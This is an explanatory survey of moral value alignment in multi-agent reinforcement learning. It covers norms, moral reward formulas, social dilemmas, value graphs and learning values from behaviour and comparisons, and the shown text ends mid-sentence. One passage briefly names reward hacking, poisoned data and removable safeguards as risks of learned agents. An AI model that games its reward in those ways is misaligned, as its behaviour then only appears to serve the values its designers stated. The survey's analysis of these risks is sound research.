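# Moral value alignment in multi-agent systems: methods and evaluation

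## Why moral values are hard to build into many interacting agents

Moral value alignment in multi-agent systems is the attempt to make autonomous programs respect human moral values while each pursues its own goal alongside the others. In this field, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and pursues a goal. Agents that share an environment form a multi-agent system if each one's results depend on what the others do. Examples range from two delivery robots meeting in a narrow corridor to programs that trade electricity for thousands of households.

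Even for a single agent, designers have to turn a word like "fairness" into something a program can act on, and people have argued over what that word means for millennia. Having many agents adds another difficulty, because the outcome depends on what all of them do. The outcome may be unfair even when one agent acts on its value exactly as its designer intended.

### Values, value systems and norms

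A moral value is a principle for judging actions or outcomes as good or bad, such as civility, fairness or beneficence. The field has no standard definition, as Rodríguez Soto (2023) notes in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*. He adopts one from moral philosophy, in which values are facts about what is good or bad and about what people ought to promote. Researchers' formulas for values differ even more than their verbal definitions.

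Much of the literature also blurs values with goals and preferences. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, found papers using the three words interchangeably and proposed a way to distinguish them. Values are the most abstract. A goal is what a value becomes in a particular context, and a preference ranks the available options according to goals and values. For a care robot in a hospital, privacy is a value, leaving the room during an examination is a goal that follows from it, and choosing the corridor over the corner of the room is a preference. An inspector who sees only the robot's goals may not be able to infer the values behind them.

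People usually hold several values at once. A value system is a set of values, ranked or weighted by importance. Two relatives of a frail patient may both care about privacy and safety but disagree about putting a camera in the bathroom because they rank those values differently.

A norm is more concrete than a value. It is a rule that obliges, permits or prohibits an action in given circumstances. For example, "do not leave rubbish in another's path" is a norm that serves the value of civility. Singh, Arrott and colleagues (2013) describe norms as standards of correct behaviour, including commitments, obligations and prohibitions. Agents can break norms, unlike ordinary program constraints. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, call norms soft constraints for this reason, and include the possibility of violation in their definition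 of a normative multi-agent system. In such a system, agents decide whether to follow explicitly stated norms, and the system specifies how far agents may change them. Somebody then has to watch for violations and apply sanctions.

### Rewards, policies and games

Most recent methods train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is called its policy.

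The standard model of this loop for one agent is the Markov decision process. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, give its five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" signals that the current state holds everything the agent needs for its decision. The best policy maximises the expected value of

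R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies five steps ahead counts for about 5.9 now. One common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action: the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and now and then tries another at random. Where there are too many states to list, a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

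Nothing in this scheme is moral. If the reward measures only how fast a robot reaches its destination, the robot will learn to shove obstacles at its neighbours whenever shoving saves time. Researchers therefore often keep two scores, a task reward for progress on the agent's own goal and a moral reward for conduct judged by a moral value. Rodríguez Soto describes the usual procedure as two steps: specify the moral reward from some body of ethical knowledge, then combine it with the task reward. The simplest combination is a weighted sum,

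total reward = task reward + w × moral reward,

in which w is the ethical weight. Suppose that carrying a piece of rubbish to a bin costs an agent three points of task reward and earns one point of moral reward. The agent will learn to carry it only if w is greater than 3. Below that number the moral reward is present in the training and makes no difference to the result.

A Markov game extends the model to several agents. The next state depends on what all of them do, and each has its own reward function. The policy that serves one agent best depends on the other agents' policies, so "the best policy" is no longer well defined on its own. Game theorists instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, though such an equilibrium can be bad for every agent.

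### What one moral agent changes

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example of a bad equilibrium. Two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, use these payoffs, with A's number first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
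| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (2 instead of 1). Tennant and colleagues call the first motive greed and the second fear. B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 by cooperating. In a social dilemma like this one, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does.

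If A is instead moral in a utilitarian sense, its reward is the sum of both payoffs. Cooperating gives A a reward of 6 rather than 5 if B cooperates, and 5 rather than 4 if B defects, so A always cooperates. B is still selfish, so it defects and gets 4, which leaves A with 1. Compared with mutual defection, the total payoff rises from 4 to 5, but the worse-off agent's payoff falls from 2 to 1, and the payoffs are now very unequal instead of equal.

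If A's designer cared about equality instead and rewarded A for small differences between the payoffs, A would defect against a defector, because payoffs of 2 and 2 are more equal than 1 and 4. The outcome would be the same as with two selfish agents. Giving B the same reward does not guarantee cooperation. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give equal payoffs, so both are Nash equilibria, and the agents may settle on defection, which pays them less. Two utilitarian agents have only one equilibrium, mutual cooperation. A group's behavior therefore depends on how many of its members have a moral reward and on which moral reward it is.

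Most real interactions are repeated, which makes them harder to predict. An agent can respond to what the other did last time, punish it or try to influence its next move. Both agents also learn at the same time, so each one's environment keeps changing as the other learns. Tennant and colleagues note that calculating the equilibria is then not always feasible, which is why so much of the evidence in this field comes from simulation. Boella and colleagues connect the difficulty to an old problem in sociology, the link between individual behaviour and the properties of a whole society. For agent designers, they write, the problem is how to make the system efficient while respecting the autonomy of its members.

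### How three lines of research met

Work on norms came first. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz published on "social laws" for artificial agent societies in 1992, and a 1995 paper addressed how to design such laws off-line, before the agents start to run. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) cites both, along with later attempts to generate norms automatically. In 2005 Boella and colleagues organised a symposium on normative multi-agent systems for computer scientists, sociologists and logicians. They were interested in how norms arise, bind and change, and drew heavily on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

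Machine ethics developed at about the same time. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, describe it as the study of how autonomous systems can behave ethically and date the rapid growth in proposed systems from a 2006 workshop. Many early systems reasoned from rules or duties. MedEthEx, a program for medical dilemmas, took a list of duties from biomedical ethics and learned from solved cases which duties should override others. Abel and colleagues objected that such programs need their principles in advance and cannot reason about conditions that nobody encoded. They proposed reinforcement learning as the general framework. In their version, the correct ethical utility function is a hidden feature of the environment, and the agent gathers evidence about it while acting. They tested the idea on two toy dilemmas, each with a single learning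 agent.

A 1994 paper introduced Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) cites it alongside decades of work on the prisoner's dilemma. Research on how norms emerge has also turned to learning agents. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), earlier studies mostly used abstract matrix or network games, while newer ones train agents in grid worlds that extend over space and time.

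Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed research combining machine ethics and reinforcement learning as of January 2024. Their search returned 605 results, of which several dozen papers were relevant. They list 22 that changed the agent's reward function and eight that changed its policy. McKinlay and colleagues reviewed 172 articles on value alignment published up to November 2023 and found that most dealt with alignment between just two agents. They suspect that work on norms for larger groups is overlooked because its authors do not call it value alignment, or because its methods do not use neural networks.

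### Rules, learning and hybrids

Tennant and colleagues place methods on a spectrum from top-down to bottom-up, extending a scheme by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. At the top-down end, experts write explicit rules or constraints. Regulators can inspect these rules, and a moral principle can be written directly as a constraint. But "harm" means different things in different settings, so no list of rules covers every case. Rules also miss preferences that people cannot put into words, and can contradict each other. In one of Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot stands motionless while its human colleagues are in danger, because moving either way would bring it closer to breaking one of its laws.

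In purely bottom-up approaches, agents infer values from examples, human feedback or experience, without any stated principles. Learned policies can pick up implicit preferences, reflect several viewpoints, generalize to some unseen situations and adapt as a society changes. They may also resist attacks better if moral training is part of the whole system from the start. But learning requires a great deal of experience and offers no guarantees. An agent may score well without behaving well, which researchers call reward hacking, or an adversary may poison its data. Simulations may misrepresent the world, and fine-tuning may add only superficial safeguards that others can remove. In social dilemmas, selfish learners tend to learn to defect.

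Hybrids combine stated principles with learning. A supervisor written in deontic logic can filter the actions available to a learning agent, or a designer can turn a principle into a moral reward and let the agent learn how to earn it. Tennant and colleagues favour hybrids because people can still inspect the principle while the agent's behaviour adapts. They concede that reward-based hybrids need a clear numerical payoff, which open-ended tasks rarely have. They list fewer faults for hybrids than for the other approaches, perhaps because few hybrids existed to examine.

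### Three places to intervene

Where the designer intervenes also matters for groups of agents. Learning-based methods change the agent, which learns values from people or trains on a moral reward. In the prisoner's dilemma above, one moral point for each act of cooperation makes both agents cooperate if each has an ethical weight above 1.

In norm-based methods, designers or the agents themselves choose a rule, or norm, such as "do not defect", enforce it, and revise it when it fails. A fine of more than 1 point leaves an agent worse off for defecting if monitors catch every defection, but the fine must exceed 2 points if they catch only half.

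Structural methods redesign the environment so that it rewards moral behaviour. Rodríguez Soto calls the result an ethical environment, in which the policy that earns the most reward is also a moral one. The reward calculation can be the same as when the moral reward is placed inside the agent. But he criticises agent-centred work for relying on learning to produce the right behaviour, and instead computes the rewards beforehand to guarantee that ethical behaviour is in the agent's interest.

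These families overlap, since a fine also changes the environment, and the same family can include both rule-based and learned methods. For example, a legislator can write a norm, or one can emerge among agents that nobody instructed.

### What counts as alignment, and who decides

Some papers on value alignment don't define it, and McKinlay and colleagues call the existing definitions "diverse and often shallow". Some authors mean the coordination of objective functions between human and machine, others mean the fit between norms and values, and others state a broad aim with little direction on how to reach it. McKinlay and colleagues define alignment as an ongoing process between humans and agents, in which people express values, apply them in different contexts and correct the results.

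The choice of definition affects what a researcher measures. Comparing two reward functions reveals little about whether a norm promotes fairness, and if alignment is defined as an ongoing process, passing a test once cannot establish it. For most of this research, value alignment can be defined as the degree to which an agent's behaviour, or a set of norms, promotes stated human values.

Calling values "stated" doesn't specify who states them. The technical question is how to build a value into a system, and the moral, or normative, question is which value to build in and who has the right to choose it. McKinlay and colleagues found far more work on the technical question. Tennant and colleagues explicitly set the moral question aside and treat values as interchangeable inputs that a user can supply.

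That division of labour works poorly even in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only four outcomes. When the utilitarian agent met a selfish one, the total payoff rose but the worse-off agent received less. An engineer who reports this as progress has already chosen total welfare over equality, and the people affected by the system may well prefer equality.

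## How a moral value is written as a formula

An engineer who wants an agent to be civil or fair has to decide what the program will count, such as the total payoff or the gap between the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. When the result is a moral reward for reinforcement learning, researchers call this task reward specification. Some researchers attach the moral value to actions, some attach it to states of the world, and others break it into properties that a program can check.

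### Norms plus scores

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) defines a moral value as a pair ⟨N, E⟩. N is a finite set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or requires one action. E is a function that scores actions from −1 to 1, where −1 means that the action strongly demotes the value and 1 that it strongly promotes it. To be consistent with N, E must give every prohibited action a negative score and every required action a score of zero or higher.

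The definition combines norms with scores because norms alone can only class actions as obligatory, prohibited or permitted. Moral philosophers have argued for a fourth kind, supererogatory actions, which are good to do but not required, such as giving to charity. With norms alone, a designer would have to make charity compulsory or treat it as merely permitted, like tying one's shoelaces. Scores can express ideals above the minimum that norms set.

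To turn the pair into a reward, each norm contributes −1 whenever the agent performs an action that the norm prohibits, or fails to perform an available action that it obliges. Otherwise it contributes 0. The score contributes a bonus, but only if it is positive:

moral reward = (sum of penalties for broken norms) + max(0, E(action)).

Negative scores therefore have no effect on the reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do this on purpose, so that the agent isn't penalized for an act that is blameworthy but still permitted, and its choices stay open. As a result, the reward reflects how good an act is, but the penalty for a prohibited act is one point whether its score is −0.1 or −1. A designer who wants a larger penalty for the worse act has to write several norms against it.

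Good deeds also stop being optional at the next step. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call an agent's behaviour ethical only if it complies with every norm and is as praiseworthy as possible, so an agent that breaks no norm but passes up a chance to do good fails the test. They concede that the definition looks too restrictive, but defend it as necessary for the guarantees they want to prove.

### The public civility game

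The running example is a small simulated street. Two agents travel from their homes to their workplaces, and the one on the left finds rubbish blocking its way. It can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but hurts the other agent if the rubbish lands on it. Or it can carry the rubbish to a bin, which is safe for everyone but takes longer. Only the left agent learns, while the right agent follows a fixed routine with a 50% chance of standing still at the start.

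The task reward is 20 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. The moral reward is based on civility, which consists of a norm prohibiting hitting the other agent and two scores, 1 for binning the rubbish and −1 for hitting. The formula discards the negative score, so hitting earns −1 from the norm alone. Binning the rubbish earns +1, and throwing it aside without hurting anyone earns 0, as does walking.

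Some invented timings show how the two rewards interact. Suppose that an agent that throws at once, and hits its neighbour, reaches the goal on its sixth step. Waiting for the neighbour to pass takes one step more than that, and going to the bin takes three steps more. Without discounting, the rewards are:

| Conduct | Task reward | Moral reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw at once and hit the neighbour | 15 | −1 | 14 |
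| Wait, then throw the rubbish aside | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Carry the rubbish to the bin | 12 | +1 | 13 |

If the designer adds the two rewards without weighting them, hurting the neighbour ties with sparing it, and the civil route comes last. With these timings, an ethical weight above 2 would put the civil route first.

### What the definition assumes away

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes moral reward, ignoring the task, is ethical by their definition. The proof assumes that at least one policy breaks no norms and also receives the largest possible bonus. Any policy that matches its total moral reward must then do both as well.

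Without that condition, the sum lets good actions offset a violation of the norm. On a street so narrow that the agent can reach the bin only by hitting its neighbour, hitting and then binning the rubbish earns −1 + 1 = 0, the same as leaving everyone alone. With two pieces of rubbish to bin, the agent would score higher by hitting the neighbour, even though the norm was supposed to be a minimum that it always respects.

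They also assume that the norms within a value never contradict each other. They set moral dilemmas aside, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a true dilemma has good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. His argument may hold for true dilemmas, but it doesn't cover badly drafted rules. If one norm obliges a robot to clear rubbish at once and another prohibits it from stopping in a corridor, a robot that finds rubbish in a corridor loses a point whatever it does, even if everyone involved knows which rule should give way. Ranking the norms, as the MoralityGym benchmark does, would settle such cases.

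*A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) introduced the civility game to study dilemmas among several agents that learn together to adhere to a value. The 2022 version has guarantees because it reduces the problem to one learner and one value.

### Values as preferences between states of the world

Scoring actions can also reward pointless work. If the left agent could take rubbish out of the bin and put it back, it would earn another point each time without making the street any cleaner. An alternative is to score the state of the street.

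*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) represents a value as a preference over pairs of states. For a given agent and value, a function takes the states before and after a change and returns a number from −1 to 1. A positive number means the agent prefers the new state. The number should depend only on properties relevant to the value. For equality between men and women, equal salaries and equal parental leave are relevant, but the general level of engineers' pay is not.

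They test this on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 6 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 9 and its partner gets 0. The state is the pair of total scores so far, x for agent A and y for agent B. They offer four possible formulas for A's value of "equality". To compare them, suppose both agents have 10 points, then A defects while B cooperates, so the totals become 19 and 10. Let g be the relative gap between the totals, |x − y| / max(x, y), and let a prime mark the values after the move.

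| What A favours | Formula | Score for this move |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller gap | g − g′ | −0.47 |
| Its own gain, scaled down by the new gap | (1 − g′)(x′ − x)/x′ | +0.25 |
| Its own gain compared with B's | ½(x′ − x)/x′ − ½(y′ − y)/y′ | +0.24 |
| Its own gain alone | (x′ − x)/x′ | +0.47 |

Three of the four equality formulas give a positive score when A exploits B. One of these compares A's gain with B's, and Sierra and colleagues describe it as favouring personal gain only if equality does not fall. The formula does not match this description, because its score is positive here even though equality falls.

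The choice of formula also changes which rules rank highest. Sierra and colleagues compared no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a graduated tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. They scored each rule by the average preference over simulated games of ten rounds. When A always cooperated and B chose at random, the graduated tax ranked first under the smaller-gap formula and last under the own-gain formula. People disagree about equality, so a framework that can express several versions of it is useful. But this one accepts any function that returns a number in the right range, so it provides no way to distinguish an unusual view of equality from greed.

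Judging states stops an agent from profiting by widening a gap and then closing it again, at least with the smaller-gap formula. This formula scores each move as the old gap minus the new one, so the scores along a path add up to the first gap minus the last.

The formula ignores how a change came about. Starting from totals of 19 for A and 10 for B, raising B to 19 scores +0.47. If totals could fall, taking 9 points from A would also score +0.47. This follows from the model's consequentialist assumption, which Montes and Sierra (2021) state explicitly, that a value's worth depends entirely on the outcomes of the actions it motivates. Someone who thinks theft is wrong even when it makes totals equal needs to add a norm against theft, or a state description that records who stole from whom.

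### Breaking a value into properties that a program can check

Osman (2025) points out in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* that much of the AI literature treats a value only as a label, such as "fairness", with no formal statement of what it means. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2023) propose connecting the label to something measurable by representing a value as a graph, with the general concept at the top, more specific concepts below it and checkable properties at the bottom. A concept can have more than one parent, so "equal treatment" can belong under both equality and social justice. Each concept and property can also have an importance, which in their examples ranges from −1, for something people oppose, to 1. A concept's importance is the average importance of the items directly below it.

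One example comes from uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to keep out members who ask for help and never offer it. Volunteers supporting older people found that definition unsuitable, since the older people mostly ask for help and do not volunteer. These volunteers understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the helpers. The framework keeps both meanings in one graph and changes the importance of their properties for each community. For the volunteers' group, the give-and-take properties have an importance of 0 and the even division of work has an importance of 0.9.

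A community can also change the properties as it gains experience. Osman and d'Inverno imagine one that first compares how often a member asks for help with how often others choose that member to help. Some members volunteer but are never chosen, so the system stops them from asking for help. The community then adds a property that counts offers to help instead.

To measure how well a community's behaviour matches its values, they multiply the degree to which the behaviour satisfies each property by that property's importance, and then average over the properties. In their worked case, give and take has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, while the division of work has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9:

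alignment = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

The formula divides by the number of properties, not their total importance, so this community would score only 0.75 even if it satisfied both properties perfectly. Its score of 0.475 is therefore about 63% of its maximum, and comparing it with the score of a community that uses different weights would mean little.

A slip in the same example shows why people need to be able to inspect such formulas. In words, fairness requires that members do not ask for more help than they offer. Osman and d'Inverno write the property as

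requests / offers > 1,

and they let satisfaction rise as the ratio rises. A program that used this formula would rate the greediest members as the fairest. A reader can catch the mistake because the verbal concept stands directly above a ratio of two counts. Still, the people who hold the value may not be the ones who check, since in this framework the community agrees on the concepts and engineers write the properties.

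### Schwartz's theory of values

Much of this work borrows from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who combined theory with surveys from many cultures. His respondents rated how important each value was as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 for a value they opposed to 7 for one of supreme importance. He grouped the results into ten broad values, including power, achievement, benevolence and universalism.

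Sierra and colleagues take from Schwartz's theory the idea that values are standards that refer to desirable goals, and they assume that each society adopts a finite set of values and orders them by importance. Osman and d'Inverno base their measure of importance on Schwartz's ratings but let each community name its own values instead of starting from his list. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) starts from Schwartz's claim that acting on any value has consequences that conflict with some values and fit well with others. Pursuing power, for example, tends to work against benevolence. Most formulas cannot express these relations. In Osman and d'Inverno's graph, the links run only from general concepts to specific ones, so nothing marks two values as opposed.

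Schwartz's theory describes the values that guide people, which are not always moral. An agent that copied a ruthless person's priorities would seek power. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from moral philosophy, but this means they cannot use a survey to determine what is good.

Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that the ten values are also too abstract to link directly to behaviour. Their example is a factory that pollutes a region. One person defends the factory because jobs and prosperity are good for the community, and another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. Both appeal to the same value, so knowing how highly each person rates it would not predict which side they take.

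### When context changes the judgement

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues accept that context matters, noting that people in many Western European countries do not consider it blameworthy to perform an abortion for a woman who has agreed to it, while people in many other countries judge it very blameworthy or prohibit it. Yet their scoring function E takes only an action as input, so in the civility game the designer includes context in the definitions of the actions. "Hit" and "throw aside" may be the same arm movement, but they get different scores because in one case somebody is standing there. This works on a street with two agents and one piece of rubbish, but in a richer environment the designer would have to foresee every circumstance that changes the judgement and define a separate action for it.

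Osman and d'Inverno's graph needs fewer such definitions, because a new community can reuse old properties with new weights. But someone still has to tell the program which context it is in. A single mother who cares for an elderly parent might belong to both uHelp communities, and the same request for help could count against her in one but not the other.

The norms-plus-scores definition also has difficulty with behaviour over time. Tzeng and Dignum argue that behaviour need not match a person's values at every moment if it does so over a longer period. They describe a person who normally cycles to work but drives in severe weather, and makes up for it by giving up a weekend trip by car. A norm against driving would make this person unethical the first time they drove. Without the norm, they would lose only the bonus for cycling, but giving up the trip would add nothing to their score unless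 the designer had included a score for it. A formula could include a term for compensation, but it would then need a rule for when a temporary lapse has become a habit.

Experts may agree on the word for a value and still be unable to give a formula for it. For income inequality alone, Osman lists the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index, and notes that there are many more. She and her colleagues are therefore working with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona to try to derive formulas from doctors' judgements. Doctors look at patient cases and mark whether a treatment promotes, demotes or does not affect each of four values from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. An algorithm then searches for the formulas that best fit their answers.

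## Learning values from what people choose and do

The doctors at Hospital del Mar judge cases one value at a time, which is unusually direct evidence. Most methods for learning values use evidence that is easier to collect. Some infer a reward function from what people do, and others fit one to people's comparisons of two courses of action. Engineers then don't have to write the reward function by hand, but they must make assumptions about how a person's values lead to the behaviour or comparisons.

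### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds the policy that earns the most. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. It assumes that the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour the program observes, acts optimally or nearly so for some unknown reward. A typical algorithm has four steps:

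1. Guess a reward function.
2. Compute the policy that earns the most under that guess.
3. Compare how often this policy and the demonstrator take each action in each state.
4. Adjust the reward to shrink the difference, and return to step 2.

If a driver usually takes the motorway but the computed policy keeps to city streets, the algorithm raises the reward for features the motorway has more of, such as speed.

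Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for example, explains any behaviour because it makes every policy equally good. Researchers therefore add a criterion for choosing among the candidates. One common method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the probability of a course of action grows exponentially with its reward. Under this assumption, people sometimes make slightly worse choices but rarely much worse ones.

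Observing only good choices also leaves it unclear how a person ranks the other options. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, imagine someone who always picks action a over b and c. Any reward function that puts a first fits the observations, however it ranks b and c. For example, an agent that learned from a firefighter who always evacuated the building first would have little basis for choosing among the other actions if the stairs were blocked.

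### Habits, norms and what behaviour leaves out

In 2016 Stuart Russell and two co-authors suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a way to achieve value alignment. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017), Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz object that people's behaviour shows what they do, which may not be right. In their example, a shopper can pay $30 for a trinket that is worth $60 to them, or steal it and risk a penalty of 100. Buying gains 30. Stealing gains 60 minus 100 times the probability of getting caught, so it gains more whenever that probability is below 30%, and a program that learns from shoppers who steal in those cases will learn to steal too.

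Faultless behaviour is also hard to learn values from, because it doesn't reveal the reasons behind it. One hospital visitor calls a nurse for a patient in pain, and another sits down and holds the patient's hand. Both follow the norm of attending to someone in pain, but a program that records only actions receives two conflicting examples. Conversely, if everyone in an office takes the lift and nobody steals, the record of their actions doesn't show that stealing is forbidden while taking the stairs is allowed. Arnold and colleagues point out that norms exist partly so that nobody has to try the forbidden actions to find out what is wrong with them.

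Some norms also depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a hospital robot that enters a corridor from the ward must continue to the pharmacy, and one that enters from the pharmacy must continue to the ward. If the state records only that the robot is in the corridor, then for any reward function there is a best policy that always turns the same way, and this policy breaks a norm on half of its visits. Arnold and colleagues prove this for an equivalent abstract case.

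Each point has a partial reply. Bad examples corrupt most kinds of machine learning, and designers can choose whom to observe, although they then make the moral judgement themselves before the learning starts. In the corridor example, designers can add the robot's previous room to the state. Arnold and colleagues accept this fix but note that inverse reinforcement learning cannot determine which part of the past to record. If the state included the robot's entire history, the robot would never be in the same state twice and could not generalize.

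They propose a hybrid agent that stores norms explicitly, in a logic that can express order in time, and maximizes reward only among the policies that satisfy the norms as far as possible. People could teach it norms in ordinary language, or it could infer them from examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, which they describe as a challenging problem. The agent can cite the norm it followed, and people can correct that norm directly.

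### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Another reply is to ask people for their judgement, since even a shoplifter can say that paying is more honest. In preference-based learning, people see two courses of action and choose the better one. Researchers usually connect these answers to a reward function R with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

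Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give an example with two car routes and two values. Efficiency is the negative of travel time and sustainability is the negative of fuel use, so numbers closer to zero are better. The last column is for a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
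| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The model predicts that people who compare the routes on efficiency alone choose the city centre 57% of the time, and that people who compare them on sustainability alone choose the motorway 69% of the time. The driver, who cares about both, prefers the motorway with a probability of 55%.

To learn the rewards from people's answers, the algorithm starts with arbitrary rewards and adjusts them until the formula's predicted probabilities match the answers as closely as possible. If 69 of 100 answers favour the motorway on sustainability, the best estimate of the gap between the two rewards is ln(69/31), or 0.8. The answers determine only this gap, because adding the same number to both rewards leaves every probability unchanged.

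Comparisons can include options that nobody would choose, so they can show how b ranks against c. But the model infers the size of the gap between two options from how often people disagree or change their minds. If all 100 answers favour the motorway, the fit keeps improving as the gap grows, so the data place no upper limit on it. This matters little if the program only has to rank routes by sustainability, but the size of the gap becomes important when the program weighs sustainability against efficiency.

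### What a value means and how much it matters

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use both kinds of learning. They first learn what each value means in a domain, which they call its grounding, from comparisons about that value alone. They then learn how much weight each agent gives to each value from the agent's behaviour. This partly answers the objection about habits. If a driver wastes fuel, the method infers that the driver gives sustainability a low weight, but the learned meaning of sustainability stays the same. Somebody still has to decide whether an artificial agent should copy that driver's weights.

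The method assumes that designers already know which values are relevant and that everyone understands them in much the same way. A value's score for an episode must be the sum of its scores for each step. Agents must choose by a weighted sum of their values, with no negative weights, and use other considerations only to break ties.

Such weights depend on the units of measurement. In the route example, if an engineer measured time in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double to −3.6 and −4.2. With the same two-to-one weighting, the city centre route would then score higher, at −9.2 against −9.6.

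For the first task, a neural network for each value takes in features of a state and an action and outputs a reward. The training data are pairs of episodes, each labelled with a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much better the first episode serves the value than the second. The Bradley–Terry formula produces this number, which here represents a degree of preference rather than a probability. People who cannot give such precise answers could rate each episode on a scale, and the formula would convert ratings of 4 and 3 into 0.73. The algorithm adjusts each network until its predictions match these numbers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the match is perfect and a chain of comparisons links all the episodes, the learned total rewards differ from the true ones by the same constant for every episode. The learned rewards then rank those episodes correctly under any weighting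 of the values.

For the second task, the algorithm keeps these rewards fixed and runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, adjusting only the weights.

The experiments tested the method in two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise can evacuate people, contain or attack the fire, prepare equipment or gather information. Its values are professionalism (good firefighting practice) and proximity (saving lives even at great risk). Containing the fire scores 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity. In Roadworld, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network, and their values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Each experiment ran ten times.

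| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 400 states, 5 actions | 714 road segments |
| Comparisons used for training | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Pairs ranked correctly with learned meanings and true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Largest average error in a weight | 0.002 | 0.22 |
| Pairs ranked correctly with learned meanings and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |

The algorithm's largest error in Roadworld was for a driver whose true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. It estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, yet its policy matched the driver's choice of routes exactly. Driving on faster roads in this network tends to use less fuel, so a driver who wants to save time behaves much like one who wants to save fuel. An agent with the estimated weights could therefore replace this driver in this part of Shanghai, but it might choose different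 routes in a city where the fast roads burned more fuel. Anyone who read the estimated weights as a description of the driver would also wrongly conclude that the driver cares about the environment.

The test conditions favored the algorithm. The comparisons came from the true rewards, without noise, and the demonstrators were programs that followed their values in the way the method assumes. For the second task, the algorithm received the exact frequencies of the demonstrators' actions, calculated from their policies. A real application would have to estimate these frequencies from a limited number of trips. Seven thousand graded comparisons are also a lot to ask of people, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say the need for human input is the main drawback of learning from comparisons.

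### Groups with different priorities

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) tests a method for whole societies on real choices. The data come from a Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The method learns one shared meaning for each of three values (time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort) and divides the travellers into groups, each with its own weights for those values.

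The algorithm alternates between assigning each traveller to the group whose weights best predict that traveller's choices and adjusting the weights and shared meanings to improve the predictions. An outer loop sometimes adds or removes a group at random to keep the search from converging too early. Throughout, the algorithm puts getting the meanings right ahead of predicting choices.

Learning the meanings first and the weights afterwards can fail even when every comparison is correct. Suppose a traveller prefers route X to Y and Y to Z. X is best and Y worst on the first value, and the reverse is true on the second. If X scores (1, 0), Y scores (0, 1) and Z scores (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the right overall order. If Z instead scores (0.3, 0.7), the order on each value stays the same, but no weights can put Z last, because its total always lies between the other two. In the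 Swiss data, learning in sequence predicted 75.0% of choices with a single group, and learning both together predicted 80.7%.

With three groups the figure rose to 84.5%:

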